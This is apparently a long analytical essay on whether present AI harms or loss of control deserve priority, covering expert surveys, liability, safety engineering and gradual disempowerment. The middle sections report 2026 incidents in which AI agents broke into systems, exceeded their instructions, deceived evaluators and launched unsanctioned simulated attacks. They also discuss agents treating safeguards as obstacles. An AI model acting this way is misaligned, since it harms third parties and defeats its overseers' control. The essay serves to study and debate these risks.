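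Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert beliefs that nobody has calibrated against real events. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Comparing the ratings for discrimination and misalignment therefore largely means comparing two groups of specialists, who may be especially worried about their own subjects. The margins of error are also wide. The 95 percent interval for power centralization runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which easily includes the estimates for misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

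The study also ranks risks by average severity, scoring each level from 1 to 5. The five highest scores lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. The scale also favors present harms. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic scores (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, the same as a risk certain to be "substantial", a level that includes between 1 and 99 deaths. Most people would consider an even chance of a million deaths worse than 50 certain deaths.

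However, the chance of catastrophe is a poor measure of harms that are widespread but rarely extreme. One expert gave discrimination by AI a 70 percent chance of being substantial, a 30 percent chance of being severe, and no chance of being catastrophic. On the study's scale, those levels run from widespread discrimination to "apartheid-like conditions". That expert's entry in the catastrophe column was zero, even though the expert forecast that serious harm was certain. A critic who puts well-documented harms first could reasonably say that the column leaves out her main reason for doing so.

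The results are still hard to reconcile with the version of the critique that dismisses misalignment, because the specialists surveyed, most of them at universities and other research organizations, did not treat it as a fantasy. Critics can reply that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues concede. That would justify lowering the figure, but not setting it near zero.

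Whether experts rank present harms above misalignment depends on the harm. They rated concentrated power level with misalignment, and slightly above it with safeguards in place. They also rated inequality and unemployment slightly above misalignment with safeguards in place. Their ratings don't support ranking discrimination that high. But the experts were forecasting how bad each problem could become by 2030, so a high score for power centralization doesn't mean that the present power of technology companies is a catastrophe. Five years is also a short time for a risk that many people expect to grow as AI improves.

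Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how much any particular measure would reduce a risk or what it would cost. With safeguards, the figure for misalignment fell by about 8 points and that for power centralization by about 7. These drops are hard to compare, because experts pictured different safeguards and a risk that starts higher has further to fall, but they may mean that the two risks are about equally easy to reduce. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some of the risks that are hard to reduce come from competition and market concentration, and so may need competition policy and labor protections as well as guardrails on models. AI Now has argued for years that the industry's structure is the problem, and specialists who also take misalignment seriously partly agree.

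### Asking without a list

When people choose from a list, the list affects their answers. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe the risks of AI in their own words, and few mentioned existential risk. These were AI researchers in general, whereas Saeri and colleagues recruited risk specialists, so the two groups would probably have answered even the same questions differently.

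The survey's open question shows what came to researchers' minds first. The answers are good evidence that AI researchers as a group are not preoccupied with extinction. They also support the claim that public debate gives extinction more room than the field does, which is an argument for the balance version. They don't establish the dismissal version, because researchers may not mention a danger even if they take it seriously, just as a homeowner asked about her worries may mention the boiler and the roof but still pay for fire insurance.

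The Delphi study asked a similar question, but had all the experts, whatever their specialty, choose from a list up to three risks that concerned them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Neither misalignment nor discrimination was in the top five. Even specialists who think misalignment has a considerable chance of causing a catastrophe mostly worry first about what people will do with AI.

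### Where the reasoning diverges

Surveys record conclusions, but two people can reach opposite conclusions for many reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where arguments about AI diverge. They used three language models to break guests' statements from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, into conclusions and premises. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. The researchers then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers agreed on everything else.

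On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82 percent as having incompatible conclusions. On average, 40 percent of the root disagreements in a pair concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a bad one.

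The result was similar for arguments about jobs, where nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

This supports Bristow and colleagues' view that different estimates of the danger are a main source of the dispute. The point matters most for the dismissal version. If people reject loss of control mainly because of what they expect AI to do, evidence about AI can change their minds, or at least those of people listening. An earlier project, which brought together experts with opposing views for months, also traced their disagreement to differences over causes and forecasts. It produced little agreement, however, so identifying the source of a dispute doesn't settle it.

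The study offers much less evidence on the ranking version. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on one subject at a time, but a present-harm critic may be pessimistic about jobs, surveillance and corporate power alike. She disagrees with someone who puts loss of control first about which of two bad things deserves the next dollar, and values could matter far more in that disagreement. Two people might agree that the chance of losing control is 5 percent and still disagree about whether a small reduction in everyone's risk outweighs a wrongful arrest. The podcast's guests are also mostly scientists and technologists, who may be less inclined than civil rights lawyers or union organizers to argue in terms of what people are owed.

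## Whether loss of control can still be ranked lower

A critic who grants that AI is capable needs some reason other than its weakness to rank loss of control low. She might say that AI is only a tool, so the danger comes from its owners. She might blame negligent companies, and say that courts and safety engineers already know how to deal with negligence. Or she might say that nobody has shown how a capable system would get from misbehaving to killing everyone. Any of these answers now has to be consistent with the disclosures several AI companies made in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their instructions, sometimes against other organizations.

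### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI stopped developing its models for a time after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped again in late September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Agents searching federal websites had done things nobody asked them to. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. No nonpublic information seems to have leaked, but OpenAI was worried enough to warn the agencies. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards,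 and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for further directions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it did worse than earlier models in both respects.

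Jackson also describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it launched unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation, so these results may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, noted that the model also attacked targets it had stated were real.

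These were cases of misalignment, because the systems pursued goals their developers had not intended, but not of loss of control. OpenAI could still halt its training runs, and it found the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests before release.

### AI as a tool

The tool view starts from a sensible complaint about language. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes the incidents seriously. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that such talk hides companies' role in setting an AI system's goals by suggesting that the model sets them on its own. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't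 mean minor. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, applies a similar idea to priorities, worrying less about AI killing everyone than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

A system can pursue a result persistently without having a mind. Nobody supposes that a thermostat wants anything, but one set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heat whenever the room is colder than that, including after somebody opens a window.

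An AI agent also works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and writes the next action. Bender accurately describes an agent as a text generator connected to other software, but this connection gives the generator feedback, so its actions need not be random. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a former risk modeler at the UK institute, recommends thinking about loss of control in terms of cybernetics, the study of systems that steer by feedback.

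Training can make an agent far more persistent than a thermostat. Suppose an obstacle blocks 90 percent of attempts at a task. An agent that tries once succeeds 10 percent of the time, while one that tries 20 independent approaches succeeds 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If developers reward success, training will strengthen whatever makes the agent keep trying new approaches. Unless they also reliably detect and penalize forbidden approaches, training gives the agent no reason to treat a safeguard differently from any other obstacle. The program that ran past the coin in the video game learned the wrong goal in a similarly mindless way.

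The tool view is still right about responsibility. People choose what to reward, which software to connect and when to release the product, and a company can't escape blame by saying that the model did it. Salvaggio's example is the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and whose failings helped change how companies build cars. The example supports his case, but it also shows where the argument about priorities goes wrong. Nobody at Chevrolet wanted the Corvair to crash, but the company's choices made it dangerous, and an AI company's choices could cause loss of control in the same way.

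Franzen claims instead that people will do more damage with AI on purpose than AI will do against their wishes. He may be right, since people already have motives for oppressing one another. But this is a judgment about probabilities, and calling AI a tool doesn't establish it. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated power centralization about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals.

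### Negligence and ordinary safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave a more practical reply in a WIRED article of November 10, 2026. According to the institute's *Press* page, she distinguishes real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and points to risk assessment as an existing field with rigorous standards, techniques and methods. Two weeks earlier, her colleague Boyan Milanov told the New York Times that the companies were responsible for failures to apply standard cybersecurity. On this view, the incidents of 2026 show companies neglecting duties that other industries accepted long ago.

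There is good evidence for that reading. In May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a governance framework that listed loss of control among the risks it assesses, so it can hardly call the danger unforeseen. Since the September pause, it has run frontier training without live internet access, a precaution it could presumably have taken earlier. Jackson accuses the company of repeatedly failing to secure its models. He also says that when its agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

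The negligence reading is compatible with the one in which an AI system acted outside its instructions, though some people treat them as rivals. The charge of negligence depends on the other reading, because leaving a system poorly guarded is careless only if it might do something its operators don't want. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) makes both points. It calls the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and says the laboratories have a moral responsibility for what they set in motion.

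#### What liability can do

English law seems able to handle such cases. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms in July, at almost the same time as OpenAI's disclosure. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence can't apply. A victim must show, among other things, that the company owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the loss. In the United States, a laboratory may not be able to defend itself by saying that its rivals are just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, and that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force for that reason.

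A test proposed by the American judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If keeping a system off the internet costs $2 million and removes a 5 percent chance of a $100 million break-in, the company should spend the money, because 5 percent of $100 million is $5 million.

Liability can't enforce Hand's test for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The test would justify spending up to $1 trillion on precautions. But the company can't pay victims more than it is worth, so its expected loss in court is at most 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the danger warrants. An extinction would leave no court to award damages at all. Society therefore has to prevent catastrophes in advance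 rather than rely on liability, which is a good remedy for smaller harms such as a break-in.

#### What risk assessment can do

Safety engineering is about prevention. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers define the system and its purpose, list the hazards, and trace how each might arise. They estimate how often each hazard would occur and how bad it would be, and add safeguards. They also write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

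This method doesn't favor common harms over rare ones. Nuclear engineers work hard to prevent meltdowns, which hardly ever happen, because they multiply frequency by severity. If AI companies adopted Khlaaf's methods, they would have to examine loss of control as well as biased outputs. The law is already moving that way. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

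It is less clear that existing methods are good enough. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in one run in 1,000, containment fails to stop it one time in 100, and monitors miss it one time in 10. If the safeguards fail independently, the agent causes harm in one run in a million. But if every attempt that defeats containment also defeats the monitors, the figure is one in 100,000. A capable agent might make such joint failures more likely by searching for weak points in each safeguard, which a worn mechanical part can't do. Computer security specialists already plan for intelligent attackers, though the attacker is not usually the product itself.

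*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies lessons from critical systems such as aircraft flight control to AI safety frameworks. One of its key questions is what the system is. This is fairly easy to answer for a flight controller but harder for a general-purpose agent, which may receive almost any task and work through almost any software.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* endorses safety cases but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. A company under criticism has an obvious interest in saying this, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject for research, which suggests that the methods need more work. A critic who wants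 AI companies to meet the standards of other industries should therefore want more research on loss of control.

### The missing steps to extinction

Khlaaf's objection to unsubstantiated claims raises the hardest question for people who rank loss of control first, which is whether they have evidence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that they don't. He disputes the argument that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster, become far more intelligent than people, and turn out to have lethal goals. Sixty years after the statistician I. J. Good first described this process, El Louadi writes, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction.

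He sorts risks into two levels on this basis. He classes labor displacement, bias and the concentration of power as observable, and superintelligence misalignment and self-improvement as speculative. He lists the current impact of both speculative risks as "none observed". He concludes that governments should deal with the observable risks first.

His case against self-improvement was reasonable when he wrote it. He says that people had devised every major advance in model design and that attempts at self-improvement had stalled after a cycle or two. His evidence of diminishing returns is weaker. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

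In 2026, models were completing machine-learning tasks that take experts many hours, which is some of the work self-improvement would require. The incidents at OpenAI don't show a system redesigning itself, but an agent can escape correction without becoming any more intelligent. Carlsmith's six claims, for example, don't include runaway self-improvement.

The claims about awareness and misalignment have held up less well. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) describes the first thematic brief from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, the panel found that agents given a seemingly benign task can form dangerous sub-goals and try to hide what they did. El Louadi also wrote that catastrophic failure rates had fallen by orders of magnitude each year, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its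 predecessors, and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier models. None of these failures killed anyone, however.

El Louadi's observable level also contains a forecast. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as the current impact of labor displacement, but "at risk" describes what may happen to those jobs.

#### How much absence proves

El Louadi says that the lack of evidence should lower our estimate of the danger. He is right, but how much it should do so depends on how likely we were to see evidence by then if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that AI will become catastrophically hard to control. If it will, she thinks there was an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign by 2025. If it won't, she would certainly have seen none. Her new estimate is:

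(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8 percent

The incidents of 2026 should then raise her estimate. If she thinks they were twice as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, it rises to about 15 percent. If she thinks careless companies would have had such incidents anyway, it hardly changes. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the same events can reasonably alarm one person and not another.

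#### What the incidents leave out

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for more precision, using a standard formula:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the damaging event, the exposure is the value of what it could affect, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall complains that "AI" is much too vague a name for a hazard. The incidents point to a more specific one, an agent that acts outside its instructions and harms third parties. But they are very little evidence of how vulnerable humanity is. Nobody has measured what fraction of the people exposed would die if such agents acted on a large scale. If there is a 50 percent chance of that happening, with 8 billion people exposed, the expected death toll is 400,000 if one person in 10,000 would die and 4,000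 if one in a million would.

To cause human extinction, AI agents would have to kill everyone. They would need to stay beyond correction, obtain what they needed to keep operating and overcome people's efforts to stop them everywhere. No incident has come close to that. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger knows the systems well, but his figure is a judgment and doesn't show how agents would cause extinction.

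### Where the line between present and future now falls

The missing steps are the best remaining reason to rank loss of control below present harms. In the earlier expected-value example, the present harm came first only if the chance of catastrophe was below 1.25 percent, and a critic who finds the later steps very unlikely could put the chance below that. But her ranking would be provisional, since the 2026 incidents are evidence against some of El Louadi's claims about what was absent, and further incidents could undermine more of them. Her case is also weaker if she includes lesser disasters, such as an agent disabling a hospital network, because they require fewer of the missing steps.

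The argument from negligence supports only the balance version. It strongly supports spending more on audits, security and enforcement, all of which would benefit people harmed by biased software. It gives no reason to put discrimination ahead of loss of control, because a negligent company can cause either one. The tool view helps us assign blame for both kinds of harm, but it doesn't rank them. Neither argument can support the dismissal version, because under either one a company's product may do serious damage that the company didn't intend.

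Some critics on the left have already begun to take loss of control more seriously. In September, The Nation, one of the magazines that Kagan-Kans criticized, published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, and told readers in the subheading to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why ruthless private companies have so much power to shape the future. A writer can take that position without deciding whether corporate power or misalignment is the greater danger.

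The incidents also make it harder to rank harms by whether they are present. The break-in at Hugging Face had a real victim, and access to Australian medical data is the kind of privacy violation present-harm critics have always cared about. A critic who gives priority to harms that AI already causes has to count these too. She can still put hiring discrimination first, since shared software screens millions of applicants and the agents have so far affected a small number of organizations. Extinction and mass unemployment are both still forecasts. The distinction between present and future harm therefore no longer separates misalignment from discrimination or lost work, because all three have already done some damage and might do much more as systems become more capable.

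## When lost jobs and concentrated power become an existential risk

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, were different from his own worries about existential risk and were not "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) cites this remark as an example of how people separate social risks from existential ones, and argues that the separation is a mistake. Other writers on existential risk now start from harms that present-harm critics have long emphasized, especially lost work, surveillance and concentrated power. They think these harms could grow or combine until civilization collapsed or people permanently lost their say over the future, even if no AI system rebelled.

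### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. The main account of it comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes their account and disputes it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve ordinary people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to take part in it.
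2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use the substitute, since those that keep relying on people fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Losing influence in one domain makes it harder to resist in the others.
6. So people could lose their influence for good, even if no AI system or person planned it.

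To see how the fourth step works, suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of which depend on people's work. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 40 units and will probably negotiate. If AI later does most of the work and only 10 units depend on people, the same strike costs 5 units, and the government can wait it out. Rulers of some oil-rich states are already in a similar position, because they can pay their soldiers without taxing most of their citizens. (Political scientists disagree about how much this weakens democracy.)

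People would first lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. The state would become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation. AI-generated material would dominate culture, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses. Each loss would make the others worse. People without wages can't give much to a political campaign, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to side with them. Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent any revolution. In the most extreme version of their scenario, they compare people's position to that of "cattle in an industrial farm".

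The second step goes far beyond what anyone has observed. Researchers have found that AI reduces hiring of junior workers in some occupations, which is far short of replacing people in almost every role. The first step overlooks retired people, who do no work for the government or for companies, yet in many countries have secure pensions and considerable influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections depend on officials and soldiers to uphold them, and that AI might replace those people too. That is possible, but the argument would then depend heavily on AI taking over the police, the army and the civil service, and much less on lost jobs in general.

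*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people and AI systems bargain with one another. People gain at first, but their average payoff eventually drops below what it was before AI. This happens sooner if AI systems compete and the ones that achieve more of their own goals spread. A small elite that controls computing and its supply chain can stay better off than before until AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't share the elite's interests. Everyone else needs AI that largely shares their interests, and needs it much earlier, partly because one ordinary person can easily take another's place.

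That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it bears on an old dispute about whether existential risk affects everyone equally. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an article saying that an existential threat from AI would "eliminate disparities between individuals" in how they experience its power. That may be true of extinction, but in a slower decline the people with the least bargaining power would probably suffer first, as present-harm critics would expect.

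### Many smaller harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The standard illustration is a machine told to make paperclips, which kills people so that they can't switch it off and then uses up the Earth's resources. (In a similar example, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over those resources to build supercomputers that will help it prove the Riemann hypothesis.)

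In the accumulative kind of existential risk, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some event causes a collapse that it can't recover from. Suppose a country could recover from a blackout of up to ten days, and five separate problems each cut the remaining limit by a fifth. The limit would fall to 10 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3 days, so the country could no longer recover from a week-long blackout.

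The disruptions may also worsen one another. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

Her main example is a story set in 2040 that she calls the perfect storm MISTER, short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Corporate resistance to taxes has helped prevent an adequate basic income. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts, and people censor themselves because they assume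 someone is watching.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments preoccupied with their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story explains well how harms that seem separate could make a disaster worse. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and leaves open how to tell when the damage has reached a dangerous threshold. The cyberattack that sets off the collapse would be an enormous disaster on its own, and the background includes AI-designed pathogens, so readers may wonder how much of the danger comes from lost jobs and surveillance.

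Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

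### Seizing power with obedient AI

In a third account, a small group uses AI to take control of a country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens as willing officials. According to an ECPS interview with the AI researcher Tom Davidson, developers could program AI systems for "complete obedience", which would give a government or company huge numbers of workers who never object.

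Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If software that always obeys replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent. It rises because far fewer people can stop the order, even though the two who remain are no more corrupt than before.

A group that seized power could ignore the government or replace it, whereas market power lets a company set its prices and terms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a 2021 dispute over the Australian government's proposal to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The companies were using market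 power to get better terms, and the two sides eventually reached an agreement.

A monopolist usually depends on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to protect its property, but someone who controls both doesn't need a monopoly. A president could misuse AI systems bought from five competing companies, so breaking up the largest AI company might do little to prevent a coup. Concentration could still make a coup easier, because the plotters would have fewer companies to win over and fewer engineers who might notice.

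This danger can arise without misalignment, and solving misalignment could make the danger worse. A system that always tries to do what its operators want would help operators who want to cancel an election. To prevent that, developers would have to build systems that refuse some orders, and somebody would have to decide which ones.

Davidson thinks AI could destroy democracy, but could also make governments more responsive and help societies coordinate. Both possibilities seem real. However, a democracy has to keep preventing attempts to seize power, because one success is enough if the group that seizes power can then disarm its opponents.

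### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's main objection to gradual accounts is that they contain only self-reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm and nothing counteracts it. He thinks this treats people as onlookers, when history suggests that they would organize. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike partly over AI, protesters have held hunger strikes, and some people have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

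Jedlička also expects AI's effects to differ between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of "global and permanent" disempowerment. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tight control over companies.

Some of this criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh's story includes protests and riots, and it allows for local recoveries. Citizens also resist surveillance, although their resistance only leads to more of it. Jedlička is right that neither account gives people much chance of success, but his own best-known examples are of people who lost, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

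Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for anyone who expects resistance to work as it has in the past. Workers have often won concessions because somebody needed their work. In the earlier example, a strike that once deprived the government of 40 units eventually deprived it of only 5. People might therefore resist just as fiercely as before and achieve much less. Differences between countries may also disappear if those that protect human workers fall behind economically or militarily.

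Jedlička answers the problem of timing with the idea of a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations about AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. A financially sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A prediction about AI might have the opposite effect, alarming people so much that they prevent it from coming true. Some winning candidates in the American elections of November 2026 had promised to stop new data centers, which gives this idea some support.

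But Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and who would defend it against its opponents. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power, perhaps permanently, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before anyone interrupted it. So he gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but fewer to doubt that it could happen.

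Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that writers on the long-term future underestimate market economies under democratic government, which have steered liberal societies past similar predicted crises. That record is a reason for some confidence, but if these institutions worked partly because they needed voters, workers and taxpayers, it is weaker evidence about a world in which they no longer do. Goldstein and Salib recognize that such a world would be different, and ask whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold in it.

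### When a loss becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses failure-mode analysis, which traces how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail for that to happen. It counts two outcomes besides human extinction as existential. In the first, civilization permanently loses the capacity it needs for a viable future. In the second, people permanently lose their influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

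They write that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either outcome must explain how the powerful would do harm and why every means of correcting them would fail. Neither dependence on AI nor a long period without control is enough, because people might still recover. For example, Indiana's fifty-year tax exemption for data centers could cost its residents a great deal, but later legislatures could try to change it.

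Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or recover it. They call that chance *Q*. The risk of permanent loss, if some dangerous process such as extreme concentration takes place, is:

Risk of permanent loss = 1 − *Q*

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of extreme concentration, and a 95 percent chance (*Q*) that people would keep or regain their influence if it happened. The risk of permanently losing that influence through concentration is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. If *Q* were 50 percent, the risk would be 10 percent. A critic who proved that a few companies already have far too much power would still not have shown how high *Q* is.

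This is a fair demand, and few accounts of disempowerment fully meet it. The argument about obedient AI probably comes closest, because it explains why one means of correction, soldiers and officials refusing orders, might stop working. It doesn't explain why rulers would never quarrel among themselves, lose a war or make a disastrous mistake, all of which have brought down dictatorships.

Sienicki and Sienicki's framework doesn't always favor skeptics, however. They point out that a calculation of existential risk has to include cases in which no catastrophe occurs. Analysts who count only wars, pandemics and cyberattacks implicitly assume that there is no chance of losing influence gradually and permanently.

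### Who has conceded what

The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use, covers lasting dystopias as well as extinction. A critic who fears that a few companies could rule everyone, and thinks that such rule could be worldwide and permanent, therefore believes in an existential risk in this sense, even if she dislikes the term.

One could also say that safety researchers have taken over the critics' subject. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute's 2018 and 2019 reports as evidence that surveillance is spreading. They argue that effects like these can be existential risk factors, which raise the chance of a catastrophe or make people less able to respond to one. For instance, AI could make nuclear war more likely by increasing rivalry between powerful countries. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* even complains, as AI Now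 might, that corporations lobby to weaken laws for profit.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Safety researchers therefore didn't have to stretch the definition to include corporate power and lost work, which more of them now treat as ways such a loss could happen.

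Asking separately whether a critic agrees about the harm, its scale and its cause helps show whether she has conceded anything. Most people in this debate agree that it is bad for workers to lose their livelihoods and for citizens to lose their say over the institutions that govern them. A union organizer can accept that without holding any view about the distant future.

Agreeing about scale is a further step. The organizer may think that companies will dominate her industry for twenty years and that later governments will curb their power. That would be a serious injustice but not an existential catastrophe. If she instead argues that the damage should come first because it will be permanent, she is relying on a forecast, so she can't dismiss loss of control just because it is also a forecast.

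They may also disagree about the cause. Kulveit and colleagues describe "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which can lead to the result without anyone intending it. AI Now argues that companies chose to pursue scale and could have developed AI differently. A critic who shares that view may accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about the harm but object that they attribute it to a trend rather than to the people responsible. She can also reject misalignment as a cause, since AI that obeys the wrong people would be enough to produce the outcome she fears.

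A critic who believes in gradual disempowerment has accepted loss of control, because that scenario ends with people unable to correct the AI systems that run their institutions. After a seizure of power, however, the new rulers still control their AI. A critic who fears only that scenario could believe in an existential risk and still consistently hold the dismissal version of the priority conclusion, that loss of control deserves little or no attention.

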